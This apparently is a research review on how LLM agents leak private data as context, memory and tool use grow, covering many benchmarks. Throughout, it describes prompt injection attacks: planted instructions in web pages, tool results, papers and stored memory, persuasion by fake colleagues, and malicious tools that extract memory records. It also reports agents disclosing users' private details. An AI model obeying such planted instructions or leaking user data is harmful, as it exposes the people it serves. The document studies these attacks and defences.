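Recent experiments still find that dilution is a problem at extreme lengths. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck when models search a million tokens of documents, and reports that simple modifications reduce it substantially but don't remove it. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) studied contexts longer than those a model was trained on, and recovered much of the lost retrieval performance by sharpening attention as the text got longer. Design choices made before training also matter. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*,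 Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those with fewer, wider heads retrieved details from long texts better, with little change on short tasks. Dilution can therefore make a model worse at retrieving details from a long text, but it doesn't have to follow the $1/n$ rate in every model.

### Counting private details

Gu also built a benchmark, PAPerBench, to measure how length affects models in practice. It has about 29,000 contexts of between 1,000 and 256,000 tokens. The language model Qwen3-235B wrote them by expanding short descriptions of fictional people over many rounds. During this process, Gu inserted seven kinds of invented private details, such as phone numbers, addresses and Social Security numbers, along with decoys that look like private details but do not count as such.

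Each context comes with twelve multiple-choice questions about privacy, such as how many phone numbers the text contains, how many private details it contains in total, or which kinds appear at least twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five models that Gu tested up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | 1K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
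| Qwen3-235B | 57 | 58 | 57 | 55 | 49 |
| Mistral-123B | 58 | 58 | 58 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 58 | 53 | 49 | 39 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60 | 60 | 59 | 45 | 30 |

All five models did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 1,000, but the decline was uneven. GPT-5.2 lost only three points up to 64,000 tokens, and Mistral-123B improved between 64,000 and 128,000. Llama-3.3-70B lost half its accuracy, though some of its errors may come from reaching its input limit of 128,000 tokens. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 8% at its own limit of 32,000 tokens. Guessing among the five options would give about 20%, so the model was probably failing to produce usable answers.

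These questions test whether a model can recognize and count private details, not whether it discloses them. Recognition matters for privacy because an agent that overlooks a phone number cannot deliberately remove it from a message. But a low score could accompany either more leakage or less. An agent that finds two of three phone numbers might remove those two and send the third, or it might never use the third.

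Models are also worse at counting private details than at recognizing them. In passages of about 150 tokens, Qwen3-235B identified every Social Security number, email address, postal address and web address, but at 1,000 tokens it answered only 57% of the questions correctly. At 64,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to near chance when it had to track three or four kinds of private detail instead of two. These scores don't directly measure leakage, because an agent doesn't need to count the other private details in a mailbox to decide whether to mention a biopsy.

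The benchmark's longer contexts probably also contain more private details to count, because Gu inserted some in each round of expansion. The theorem keeps the number of relevant tokens fixed, so the benchmark results do not isolate the effect of dilution. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-235B did much worse when each kind of detail appeared only once, which suggests that isolated secrets are the easiest to miss.

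PAPerBench also tests how well models use private information by asking them to choose the response that best fits a user's stated preferences and constraints. GPT-5.2's accuracy on this task fell from 66% with 1,000 tokens of context to 49% with 128,000. A model that overlooks a user's preferences in a long context could also overlook a request to keep something private, such as from a landlord.

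GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and how much better current models would do on these questions is an open question. The retrieval research suggests that developers can reduce dilution, but a model must also judge whether to share the passages it finds, and better recall could lead it to disclose more.

### Do larger models leak because they notice more?

*CI-Work*, the test of office assistants, offers some evidence that better recall can increase leakage. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models passed on more of the information the task needed and also leaked more of the sensitive information.

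*CI-Work* offers two explanations for why larger models committed more violations. Smaller models may miss sensitive details in long, messy material such as meeting transcripts, which would protect those details by accident. Larger models may also follow the user's request more closely, at the expense of unstated norms. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier benchmark, CIMemories, in which larger models committed fewer violations. *CI-Work*'s contexts are about 18 times longer on average, so smaller models have more chances to miss something. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and settings, so length may not be the reason for the different results.

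A test of the first explanation could give each model the same material and ask a question that can be answered only from the sensitive entry. If smaller models often fail to answer, they are overlooking the entry. If they answer correctly but still leave the entry out of their messages, the difference must lie in how they select what to include. A test of the second explanation could keep the material fixed and add an explicit list of what to withhold. If the larger models then leaked less than the smaller ones, their problem would be following unstated norms.

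*CI-Work* did not run these tests, and its comparison covers only one family of models. GPT-5 also leaked more when the entries were longer, so more text does not always make a model overlook more.

Smaller models can be less safe than larger ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing planted instructions. Small models followed the instructions 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models. According to the paper, some low rates reflect models that failed to produce any usable output.

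### Passwords in mixed company

Models can also lose track of what is sensitive when the context is not very long. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated banking agent. They gave six models 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. In the material the agent read, they planted an instruction to email the user's private data to an attacker. They used four versions of the instruction, requesting a password alone, a password with one other personal detail, a password with two others, or other details without a password.

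When the attacker asked only for the password, Llama 4 was the only one of the six models that ever complied. When the attacker also asked for one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 19% of tasks and Llama 4 in 13%, while the other four models still withheld it. When the attacker asked for two other details along with the password, four of the six models leaked it in at least some tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues saw the same trend in an extended test with other highly sensitive data, such as passport and credit card numbers.

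The results are noisy. A rate of 19% is three tasks out of 16, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password with one additional detail but not with two. The study's headline success rate counts a leak of any private detail, so only the separate figures for passwords show whether a model became worse at protecting the password.

A plausible explanation is that models have learned to refuse requests for passwords, but recognize such requests less reliably when they are part of a longer list. If so, disclosure depends on how the sensitive item is presented, and an agent summarizing a whole customer record could make the same mistake without an attacker. Dilution by length is an unlikely explanation, because the request grew by only a few words and the agent had the same amount of private data available in every version.

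All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist simple planted instructions much better. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested one fixed planted instruction in three kinds of task. The instruction's highest success rate in any of them was 0.6% against GPT-5.6, 2.6% against Claude Opus 5, and 21.5% against the smaller GPT-5-mini.

### Do planted instructions lose force in a longer text?

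Experiments mostly find that an attacker's instructions are no less effective in a long context than in a short one. If long contexts diluted whatever they contain, a single planted sentence would have less effect in a mailbox summary than in a short email.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested 694 questions in two forms, one with a short passage and one with the same passage expanded to about 4,000 words. Both forms contained an unrelated instruction, such as to write an advertisement. Without any defense, the average rate at which models followed this instruction stayed at about 87% for Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 70% to 76% for Llama 3.1 70B, and fell from 76% to 73% for Qwen3-30B. The longer passage reduced the two Llama models' accuracy on the user's question more than it changed how often they followed the instruction.

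Some defenses did weaken. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B followed the planted instruction with different additions to its prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder before the passage not to follow instructions in it | 43% | 81% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| User's question repeated after the passage | 29% | 25% |

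Phan and colleagues attribute the failure of the two warnings to dilution. But repeating the user's question after the passage worked slightly better in the longer text, so position may matter as much as length. Lengthening the passage puts thousands of words between a reminder at the start and the model's answer, but a question at the end stays close to the answer.

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they asked models to review scientific papers. Each paper contained a message, supposedly from the conference organizers, demanding a high score. The researchers kept the message the same and varied how much of the paper the model received.

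| Text supplied | No defense | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

PromptLocate tries to find and delete the planted text, and MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama trained to ignore it. Both worked well on an abstract and much worse on a full paper. The exact figures in the last row are doubtful, because they match the averages over all four tasks in the benchmark. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues report 56% and 100% for these defenses on full papers, which would make the increase even larger.

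A longer context may dilute the signal a defense relies on, or it may change the relative positions of the competing instructions. The reported results cannot separate these two explanations. In the benchmark's code-review task, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the planted text came first and 87% when it came last, so position has some effect.

In the same benchmark, a fake message from an authority succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases on average, compared with 8% when there was no attack. So although GPT-5.6 almost always resisted a fixed instruction in the other test, it does not resist every attack. A demand for a favorable review may look less suspicious than an order to take an unrelated action.

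Neither study measures the theft of private data. *ContextLeak* (2026) comes closer, testing an attack that makes an agent send its conversation history to a malicious tool. The attack worked about equally well across the history lengths tested. If the same share of a history leaks whatever its length, a longer history leaks more data.

Planted instructions can succeed less often when they appear later in a task. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an instruction in one of the first five results that an agent would receive from its tools. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials at the first position, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and none after that. The rate fell mainly because the agent had often finished the task before reaching the instruction. At the second position, it encountered the instruction in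 seven of 20 trials and followed it in four of those. These numbers are too small to tell whether the agent was also less likely to follow later instructions that it did read.

*SEAL* (2026) provides better evidence of weakening. Plain planted instructions often worked against Llama 3.1 8B in the first round of an interaction, but they worked far less often afterwards as the context filled with other material. Instructions stored in an agent's memory seem to last longer. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found no consistent decline in their success after up to five harmless interactions, probably because an agent can retrieve a stored instruction afresh in a later session, so the text added in the meantime does not bury it.

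## Does leakage build up as an agent remembers more?

An assistant that rarely leaks in any one task can still disclose a good deal over a year of use, because each task is another chance to leak a private detail. Unsafe replies also seem to become more common as an agent's memory fills up, and facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when someone combines them.

### One detail, many tasks

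Suppose an assistant remembers its owner's biopsy and has a probability $p$ of wrongly mentioning it in each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it has mentioned the biopsy at least once after $T$ tasks is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

This is the earlier formula for the any-leak rate, with tasks in place of items. If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 33% after 40 tasks and 87% after 200. Keeping that chance below 5% over 200 tasks would require a leak in fewer than one task in 3,900, and a test with a few hundred runs cannot confirm a rate that low.

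Real leaks are not independent. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but a tenth of the owner's details each have a 10% chance of leaking in any task and the rest never leak. After 40 tasks, nearly all the vulnerable details have leaked, and almost nothing new leaks after that. The total leaked is about 10% of the owner's details, compared with the 33% that the formula predicts after 40 tasks.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant mentions the biopsy only when it writes to the landlord, and always does so then. If one of its 40 tasks is a letter to the landlord, the average leak rate is 2.5%. The formula then gives a 64% chance of a leak over the 40 tasks, but the leak is certain because one of them is the letter.

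### Forty tasks with GPT-5

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) measured how leakage builds up, using profiles of ten invented people. Each profile has about 147 attributes, such as an income, a change of medication or the case number of a divorce. The model receives the whole profile in its context and writes a message for a particular purpose, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. Each profile comes with about 46 of these tasks.

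An attribute that one task requires may be inappropriate to share in another. GPT-5 therefore labelled every combination of attribute and task three times, as someone very protective of their privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three personas agreed, and ignored the other combinations as ambiguous. This left about seven attributes to share and 84 to withhold in an average task. The violations are therefore fairly clear-cut, at least in GPT-5's judgment.

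The main measure is the share of attributes that a model has revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five sampled replies per task instead of one, the share reached 25.1%.

The rise over 40 tasks is too steep for every task to have been as safe as the first. At 0.1% per task, the total would have reached only 4%, even if no attribute had leaked twice. Some tasks were much riskier than others. In the loan application, GPT-5 revealed at most 1.4% of the inappropriate attributes of any kind over five replies. When it described symptoms to an emergency room, it revealed 25% of the inappropriate health details. It often recognized which kind of information a task needed but shared too much of it.

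Many attributes leaked in some replies but not in others. One round of replies revealed 9.6% of attributes, and five rounds together revealed 25%. If every attribute had the same chance of leaking, independently in each round, five rounds would have revealed about 40%. The actual total was lower because some attributes leaked repeatedly, but it was still far above 9.6% because many leaked only some of the time. For a user who always sends the first draft, 9.6% is the better estimate of leakage.

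With five replies per task, the other models' leakage rates ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also passed on the smallest share of the necessary information, 44% compared with GPT-5's 57%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

These totals combine leaks to many recipients. A landlord might learn about a suspended nursing license and an employer about a divorce case, but no single recipient would have a quarter of the profile unless the recipients shared what they had learned.

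### A larger memory, the same tasks

As a person keeps using an agent, the number of tasks and the size of the memory grow together. To separate the two, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a further test of GPT-5 on five profiles, in which they kept the number of necessary attributes fixed and gradually added to the memory ones that were inappropriate to share. Violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary information that GPT-5 passed on stayed level.

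In *CI-Work*, by contrast, the leaked share fell, but the necessary information grew along with the sensitive entries. *CIMemories* also measures leakage differently, counting leaks over all tasks and five replies per task. Adding attributes to each task's memory may have given each attribute more tasks in which to leak. The overall rate could then rise even if an attribute was no more likely to leak in any one task.

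Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the risk per task more directly in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of interactions and tested each copy with the same requests. They also ran every request without memory. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory.

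The violation rate rose as the memory grew, both for office assistants and for agents with access to a user's files and passwords. Changing the order of the interactions made little difference, which suggests that the accumulated content caused the increase. So $p$ in the formula can itself increase as someone keeps using an agent.

The office assistants' violation total also included mistakes other than leaks, such as using an outdated address or making an unauthorized promise. The highest rates came from requests on which at least one agent had failed in a pilot, so they overstate the ordinary risk. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose.

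On the mailbox of one Enron employee, total violations rose over time both for an agent with memory and for one without. A running total cannot fall, and the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The comparison without memory was essential because a business that counted incidents after switching on memory could see the same increase even if memory had no effect.

### Training a model to ignore what it should not use

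*It Takes Two* describes a training method, SELFCI, that largely prevented the build-up in a small model. It starts from an ideal in which inappropriate information has no effect on the reply:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, x) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, x)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible reply, $x$ is the task, $A$ is the information the task needs, and $D$ is everything else in memory. A model that met this condition would give each reply with the same probability whether its memory held ten inappropriate facts or ten thousand, so the amount of private data would no longer affect leakage.

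To approach this ideal, *It Takes Two* (2026) uses two copies of the model as teachers. One receives explanations of why the task needs certain details, and the other of why other details do not belong in the message. Training moves the model towards words that both teachers assign a high probability.

The researchers tested the method on *CIMemories* with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, again sampling five replies per task. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had revealed about 26% of the attributes it should have withheld, while the trained model stayed below 5%. With an earlier method that scores whole replies, the figure was about 21%.

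The trained model still shared information that tasks needed. On the method's own test set, its score for including this information fell only from 66% to 64%. Leakage fell much less on PrivacyLens, a test of agents that use tools, going from 57% to 47%. The training examples were synthetic and explicitly labeled what to share, so they may have resembled the tasks in *CIMemories* more closely than those of a tool-using agent.

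Training can also make leakage worse. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever information seemed relevant without asking. None of the examples contained a privacy violation, but the models' accuracy on *CIMemories* fell by 15% on average. Accuracy hardly changed for models trained on the same requests with an assistant that asked permission first.

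### When the other side replies

Leaks can also build up within a single task if it involves a conversation. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) adapted *CIMemories* into dialogues between two agents. One acted for a user, and the other played the recipient, such as a psychiatrist or a landlord. The user's memory stayed the same, but the conversation lasted either one turn or six.

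The researchers compared the two lengths on three models, measuring the share of inappropriate attributes that leaked anywhere in the conversation. The share rose from 1.6% to 4.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, stayed at 2.4% for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and rose from about 0.6% to 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's headline finding that leakage can triple therefore applies to only one of the three models. An appendix table gives these percentages as ten times larger than the main text does.

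Even for that model, leakage built up more slowly than the formula predicts, since six independent turns at 1.6% each would give about 9%. For almost every model, leakage per turn peaked in the first or second turn and then declined. Each further turn would probably add less leakage, much as an attacker's later queries against a fixed store return fewer new records.

### How a memory becomes more revealing

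In the *CIMemories* tests, the researchers wrote the memory in advance. In practice, an agent's replies influence what its user says next, and therefore what the agent stores. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users talking with a support agent over 80 sessions. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, occupation and health insurance, taken from US census data.

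The agent saved a summary of every session, and in one of two versions it could read its earlier summaries during later conversations. A language model tried to infer the user's attributes from the full set of summaries. With all four models tested, the summaries eventually revealed more when the agent could read them, and the gap generally widened over the sessions. With one model, they revealed more only after about half the sessions, because conversations with memory were shorter and the set of summaries grew more slowly at first.

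This experiment measures what someone could learn by obtaining the record, not what the agent disclosed to outsiders. It suggests that an agent can make its memory more revealing by using it. In one example, the agent assumed from an earlier session that the user worked changing shifts. The user confirmed this and added a new detail, which went into the next summary.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed every mention of certain attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. The number of attributes the model newly inferred fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. Users' disclosures fell about twice as much as would be predicted from the effect of each mention on the user's next message. One disclosure therefore made later ones more likely, a dependence that the simple formula leaves out. A language model played the users, but in a pilot with eight people, memory also led to more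 inferences.

### Facts that reveal more together

Counting attributes one at a time misses what they reveal in combination. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 20 belongs to a certain gym. If these facts are unrelated, only about one resident fits all three, although each fact alone fits at least a thousand. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of facts in memory. Most pairs of facts reveal nothing new, but ten facts make 45 pairs and 100 facts make 4,950.

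An agent can make such a connection itself and state it in a reply. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 synthetic cases in which a user's past sessions together reveal something sensitive that no single session reveals. For example, one session might contain the date of an appointment, another the code used to book it, and a third a directory showing that the code means counseling at a particular clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task that does not require the connection, such as writing a packing list for the appointment.

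The researchers tried six memory systems, each retrieving at most five records for the model Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a case only if the model stated the full connection, including the person, service, place and date, in at least two of three replies. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model had the original sessions in its context and 0% when it had no history. Supplying everything in the memory instead of only the retrieved records raised the rate for all six systems, to between 6.6% and 17.7%.

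Another test examined what made the connection possible by replacing the names and labels that linked records to each other, while leaving the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the original sessions as separate items. The model was much less likely to disclose the same sensitive values together when they were harder to link to one person.

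An outsider can also combine information from several outputs. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey, calls this composition, as distinct from inference based on a single response. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) demonstrated it with several agents that each revealed only harmless information.

Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied composition in an agent that answers questions using a company's private documents and the web. Another model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to work out what the documents contained. In one example, the agent searched twice for the growth in a shop's online traffic, then ran a different search that included the figure 15%. An observer could guess that the shop's traffic had grown by 15%.

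With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the agent, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to answer more accurately raised this to 51.8%, and web searches per task rose from 3.8 to 7.4. Training that also penalized searches that revealed private information cut leakage to 6.5%, even though the agent still made more searches per task (5.1) than before training. It named the company in 16.8% of searches instead of 42.9%. As in MemJoin, hiding the link between the facts and their subject seems to have mattered more than the number of pieces. The observer saw every search in order, so these rates are close to a worst case.

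No experiment appears to have gradually increased the number of facts an agent has about one person and measured how often it reveals a new conclusion drawn from them. The cases in MemJoin span only four or five sessions, and *MosaicLeaks* is about companies rather than individuals. It is therefore unclear how quickly this risk grows with the size of an agent's memory.

Checking each reply separately cannot catch a disclosure that emerges only from several replies together. *DP-MemView* (2026) instead applies differential privacy to everything an agent produces from its memory, so one guarantee covers the whole series of replies. Such guarantees weaken as replies accumulate. In the simplest method of adding up the privacy loss, if one reply can change the odds of any conclusion about a protected attribute by a factor of at most 1.01, 40 replies can change them by a factor of up to 1.49, and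 400 replies by a factor of up to 54.

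## What matters besides the amount of data?

The choice of model, the attacker's skill and the wording of a request can each affect leakage more than a large change in the amount of data. With the amount of data held constant, the rate at which agents leaked any private data has ranged from 0% to 99% across models, and has been 100% with one wording of an attack and 0% with another. In comparison, making an agent's memory ten times larger roughly doubled the number of records an attacker extracted.

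These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the factors precisely. For example, the number of leaked items can double while the share of cases with at least one leak stays at 100%. Comparisons are more reliable in the few studies that vary both the amount of data and another factor in the same setup.

### The model

*SwarmLeak* tested five models with the same attacks and the same amount of private data. Each model ran an agent in a workplace group chat. In one case, the agent represents a nurse trying to fix a patient's failed referral to home care. The agent can look up that patient's record, but its instructions forbid it to post any of five protected fields, such as the patient's name or record number. An attacker posing as a colleague tries to persuade it to post them. Each model went through 168 runs against a single attacker, one for each combination of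 24 cases and seven persuasion strategies.

| Model | Runs in which it looked up protected data | Runs with a leak | Average share of fields leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100% | 99.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95.2% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 64.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |

Size does not explain the order. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, a quarter as many as GPT-OSS, and never leaked.

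The two models that leaked least avoided leaks in different ways. Muse Glimmer rarely looked up the protected fields, while GLM looked them up in 108 runs but posted one in only one of those runs. GPT-OSS leaked in about 62% of the runs in which it had looked up protected data, compared with about 1% for GLM, so the difference between GPT-OSS and GLM comes almost entirely from what they did with the data after retrieving it.

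How often a model leaks the protected data it retrieves affects how much the amount of data can matter. If GLM 5.2 retrieved protected data in every run and otherwise behaved the same, its any-leak rate would rise only from 0.6% to about 0.9%. The same increase in exposure would produce far more leaks from a model like GPT-OSS. However, GLM 5.2 also played the attacker in every run, so its low leak rate may not hold against a different attacker.

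*Capable but Careless* found a similarly wide range without any attacker. It tested fifteen agents on the same 117 everyday tasks in a workspace with messages, a calendar, a to-do list, a map, a shopping cart and a code editor. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a colleague a status update with what remains on her to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7, operating the apps itself, sent all twelve entries, including ones about a vet and a plumber.

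Six of the fifteen agents included all the necessary information in more than 75% of tasks. When these six received the workspace as text, Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of tasks, excluding refusals, while the other five leaked in 78% to 98%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Across all fifteen, agents that completed more tasks tended to leak more, but with so few agents the correlation of 0.49 could be due to chance.

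The absolute leak rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers used an automated search to find tasks that three other models completed while leaking something serious, and kept only those. The ranking of agents is more informative than these rates. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, both released after the researchers built the test, leaked in 28% and 45% of the tasks they attempted.

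A model's leak rate also depends on its instructions. In one test, researchers told agents to state who the recipient was and what would be appropriate to share with them before writing anything. This reduced average leakage across three models from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 86%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, leakage fell from 92% to 29%. The agents had the same private data in both versions, so a few sentences of instruction mattered about as much as switching to a much more careful model.

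### The output channel

Huang and colleagues attacked five models through several channels. Two agents drew on a memory of past requests, and a third answered questions from private documents. A fourth used tools and could leak a secret by putting it into the arguments it sent to a tool or by repeating one that a tool had returned. The researchers also gave the tool agent control prompts that kept the task but removed the request to reveal private data. The table gives any-leak rates in percent.

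| Model | Memory | Documents | Tool arguments | Tool arguments, control | Tool results | Tool results, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100 | 95 | 28 | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 100 | 98 | 27 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 100 | 80 | 31 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that memory is a special case with an especially high risk, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel. The memories held 200 records and the agents retrieved three or four per query, while the document and tool stores held five items and the agents retrieved two. The tasks and attack queries also differed.

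The queries alone can produce a difference this large. When the researchers replaced their attack on the shopping agent's memory with a cruder request, the any-leak rate fell from 100% to zero for all three models tested. On the documents, a crude request produced far more complete leaks than the main attack. An attack that works well on one channel can fail on another, so a comparison of channels partly measures how well the attacker has adapted to each.

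The two tool channels allow a fairer comparison because they share the same task, store and retrieval depth. For the MiniMax and Qwen models, leakage was about ten percentage points higher through tool results than through tool arguments. For GPT-4o, the any-leak rate was almost the same in both channels, but the complete-leak rate was 49% through arguments and 100% through results. Instructing GPT-4o not to disclose secrets reduced its any-leak rate to 20% through results but only to 46% through arguments.

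In Huang and colleagues' tests, the control prompts affected leakage more than any change in the amount of data. With the same five items in the store, the control prompts reduced DeepSeek's any-leak rate from 100% to zero in both tool channels. But when they removed parts of the attack one at a time, MiniMax-M2.7 leaked through tool results in 12% of queries with the control prompts and only 3% with the full attack. They do not explain this reversal, but the main result held for all five models in both channels.

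In *Capable but Careless*, most agents leaked some private details without an attacker when those details were mixed in with the items the user wanted to share. The controls don't show that such leaks are rare, because the control tasks gave the agent little reason to mention a secret.

### The attacker

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) kept the agent and its data the same and changed the model behind the attacker. The agent worked for a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. Its instructions marked each part of the patient's record as suitable or unsuitable to share. The attacker posed as the insurer's representative and had up to 100 turns of conversation to learn the patient's family medical history, which was marked unsuitable to share.

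The attacker succeeded in 55% of conversations when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, 65% on Qwen 2.5 32B and 90% on Llama 3.1 70B. There were only 20 patients, so the gap between the two smaller models is two conversations. The comparison between the two Llama models is stronger because they belong to the same family and differ by seven conversations. If they were equally good attackers, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

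The method of attack also mattered. With the 32-billion-parameter model, an attacker that chose a new tactic after each reply succeeded in 75% of conversations. An earlier method that sent up to 100 separate questions, with no memory of previous answers, succeeded in 15%. When the other party was an ordinary user with no interest in the family history, the agent finished the task within a few turns and leaked nothing. The same agent with the same records leaked in 0% to 90% of conversations, depending on who was asking.

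More attackers do not necessarily extract more data. *SwarmLeak* compared a single attacker with a team of four that posed as different colleagues and planned together in a private chat. Both had a budget of 200,000 tokens per run. The single attacker did at least as well against every model. The largest gap in any-leak rates was for GPT-OSS, which leaked something in 59% of runs against one attacker and 45% against four. Against Nemotron, both nearly always got something, but the single attacker got 85% of the fields on average and the team got 68%.

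One likely reason is that teamwork uses up the budget. The team's 200,000 tokens also had to cover its private discussion, choosing who spoke next, and rereading the conversation before each message, so the team may have made fewer requests to the agent. Consistent with this, GPT-OSS looked up protected data in 79% of runs against teams and 95% against single attackers. Teams might do better with a larger budget. Each run also ended at the first leak, so the shares describe what the agent gave away in one reply, and a longer attack could change which type of attacker does better.

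The attack strategy mattered more than how many attackers there were. A single attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS in 46% of runs with the least effective strategy and 83% with the most effective. Each figure comes from only 24 runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### How often an attacker gets a chance

An attacker who controls a tool has to wait for the agent to use it. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on agents that keep each user's memory separate. Separation stops one user from extracting another's records through ordinary queries, but an agent may still include remembered details in what it sends to an outside service, such as a weather tool. A malicious service can send replies that lead the agent to retrieve and send more records.

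The figures below come from tests of an agent with a memory of 200 medical conversations. The agent normally ran on GPT-5 mini and retrieved three records at a time. The researchers varied several other factors, so their effects on the leaked share can be compared within one study.

| What changed | Settings | Leaked share of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Times the user triggered the malicious tool | 1, 5, 20 | 14%, 25%, 47% |
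| Records retrieved at a time | 2 to 6 | about 60% to 90.5% |
| Method of attack | four methods | 3%, 12.5%, 30%, 80% |
| Model running the agent | three models | 69% to 80% |
| Memory software | three systems | 55% to 80% |

The first row comes from tests in which the user then asked unrelated questions in the same conversation. The other rows come from tests with 200 triggers. Tripling the number of records retrieved at a time multiplied the leaked share by about 1.5. The best attack extracted more than 25 times as much as the worst, which was adapted from the method in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*. That method was not designed for this route, which partly explains the gap. The choice of model mattered much less than in *SwarmLeak*, but the three models here were all highly vulnerable.

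The number of triggers is a poor measure of how many chances the attacker had to extract records. One trigger allowed five retrievals of three records each, or about 15 records. But Gao and colleagues extracted 28 records after one trigger, because their attack stayed active in the conversation and resumed when the user asked something else. In another test, the attack's instructions entered the agent's long-term memory. One trigger then extracted 76.5% of the records over the next 200 ordinary questions, even though each question began a new conversation. Limiting how often an agent can call a tool would not necessarily limit the attack by the same factor.

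In this version of the attack, the leaked share peaked at about 80% when the agent retrieved five records at a time and dropped when it retrieved six. Gao and colleagues suggest that the stored instructions had less influence when more records surrounded them. Retrieving more records at a time can therefore expose more data, but it can also weaken an attack that relies on instructions stored among those records.

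### Connecting a tool

A model that can keep a secret in a plain conversation may still give it away once it has tools, so it is hard to separate the model's effect on leakage from that of the system around it. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two effects separately. They tested ten agents built on models from 2024, and each leaked under at least one of 14 types of attack.

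In a test of models alone, two Llama 3.1 models had a four-digit secret in their standing instructions, along with an order to keep it confidential. Averaged over the 14 attacks, the 8-billion-parameter model leaked the secret in 14.6% of attempts and the 70-billion-parameter model in 22.4%. Neither model leaked it in response to 100 harmless questions.

They then gave each model one tool, such as a calendar or an email account, and moved the secret into it. The attacks now told the agent to use the tool and reveal what it found. The leak rate rose to 20.3% for the smaller model and 63.0% for the larger one. There was still only one secret, so the increase cannot come from having more private items.

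Evertz and colleagues conclude that connecting tools makes agents much more vulnerable. Their results are compatible with this, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The secret moved from the standing instructions, where it had appeared alongside the order to protect it, to the tool, where it sat among other entries. The researchers also rewrote the attacks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference. A cleaner test would connect the tool but leave the secret in the standing instructions, then paste the tool's contents into the context of a model without tools. The paper also claims that tools increase the risk even without an attacker, but every trial with a single tool included an attack.

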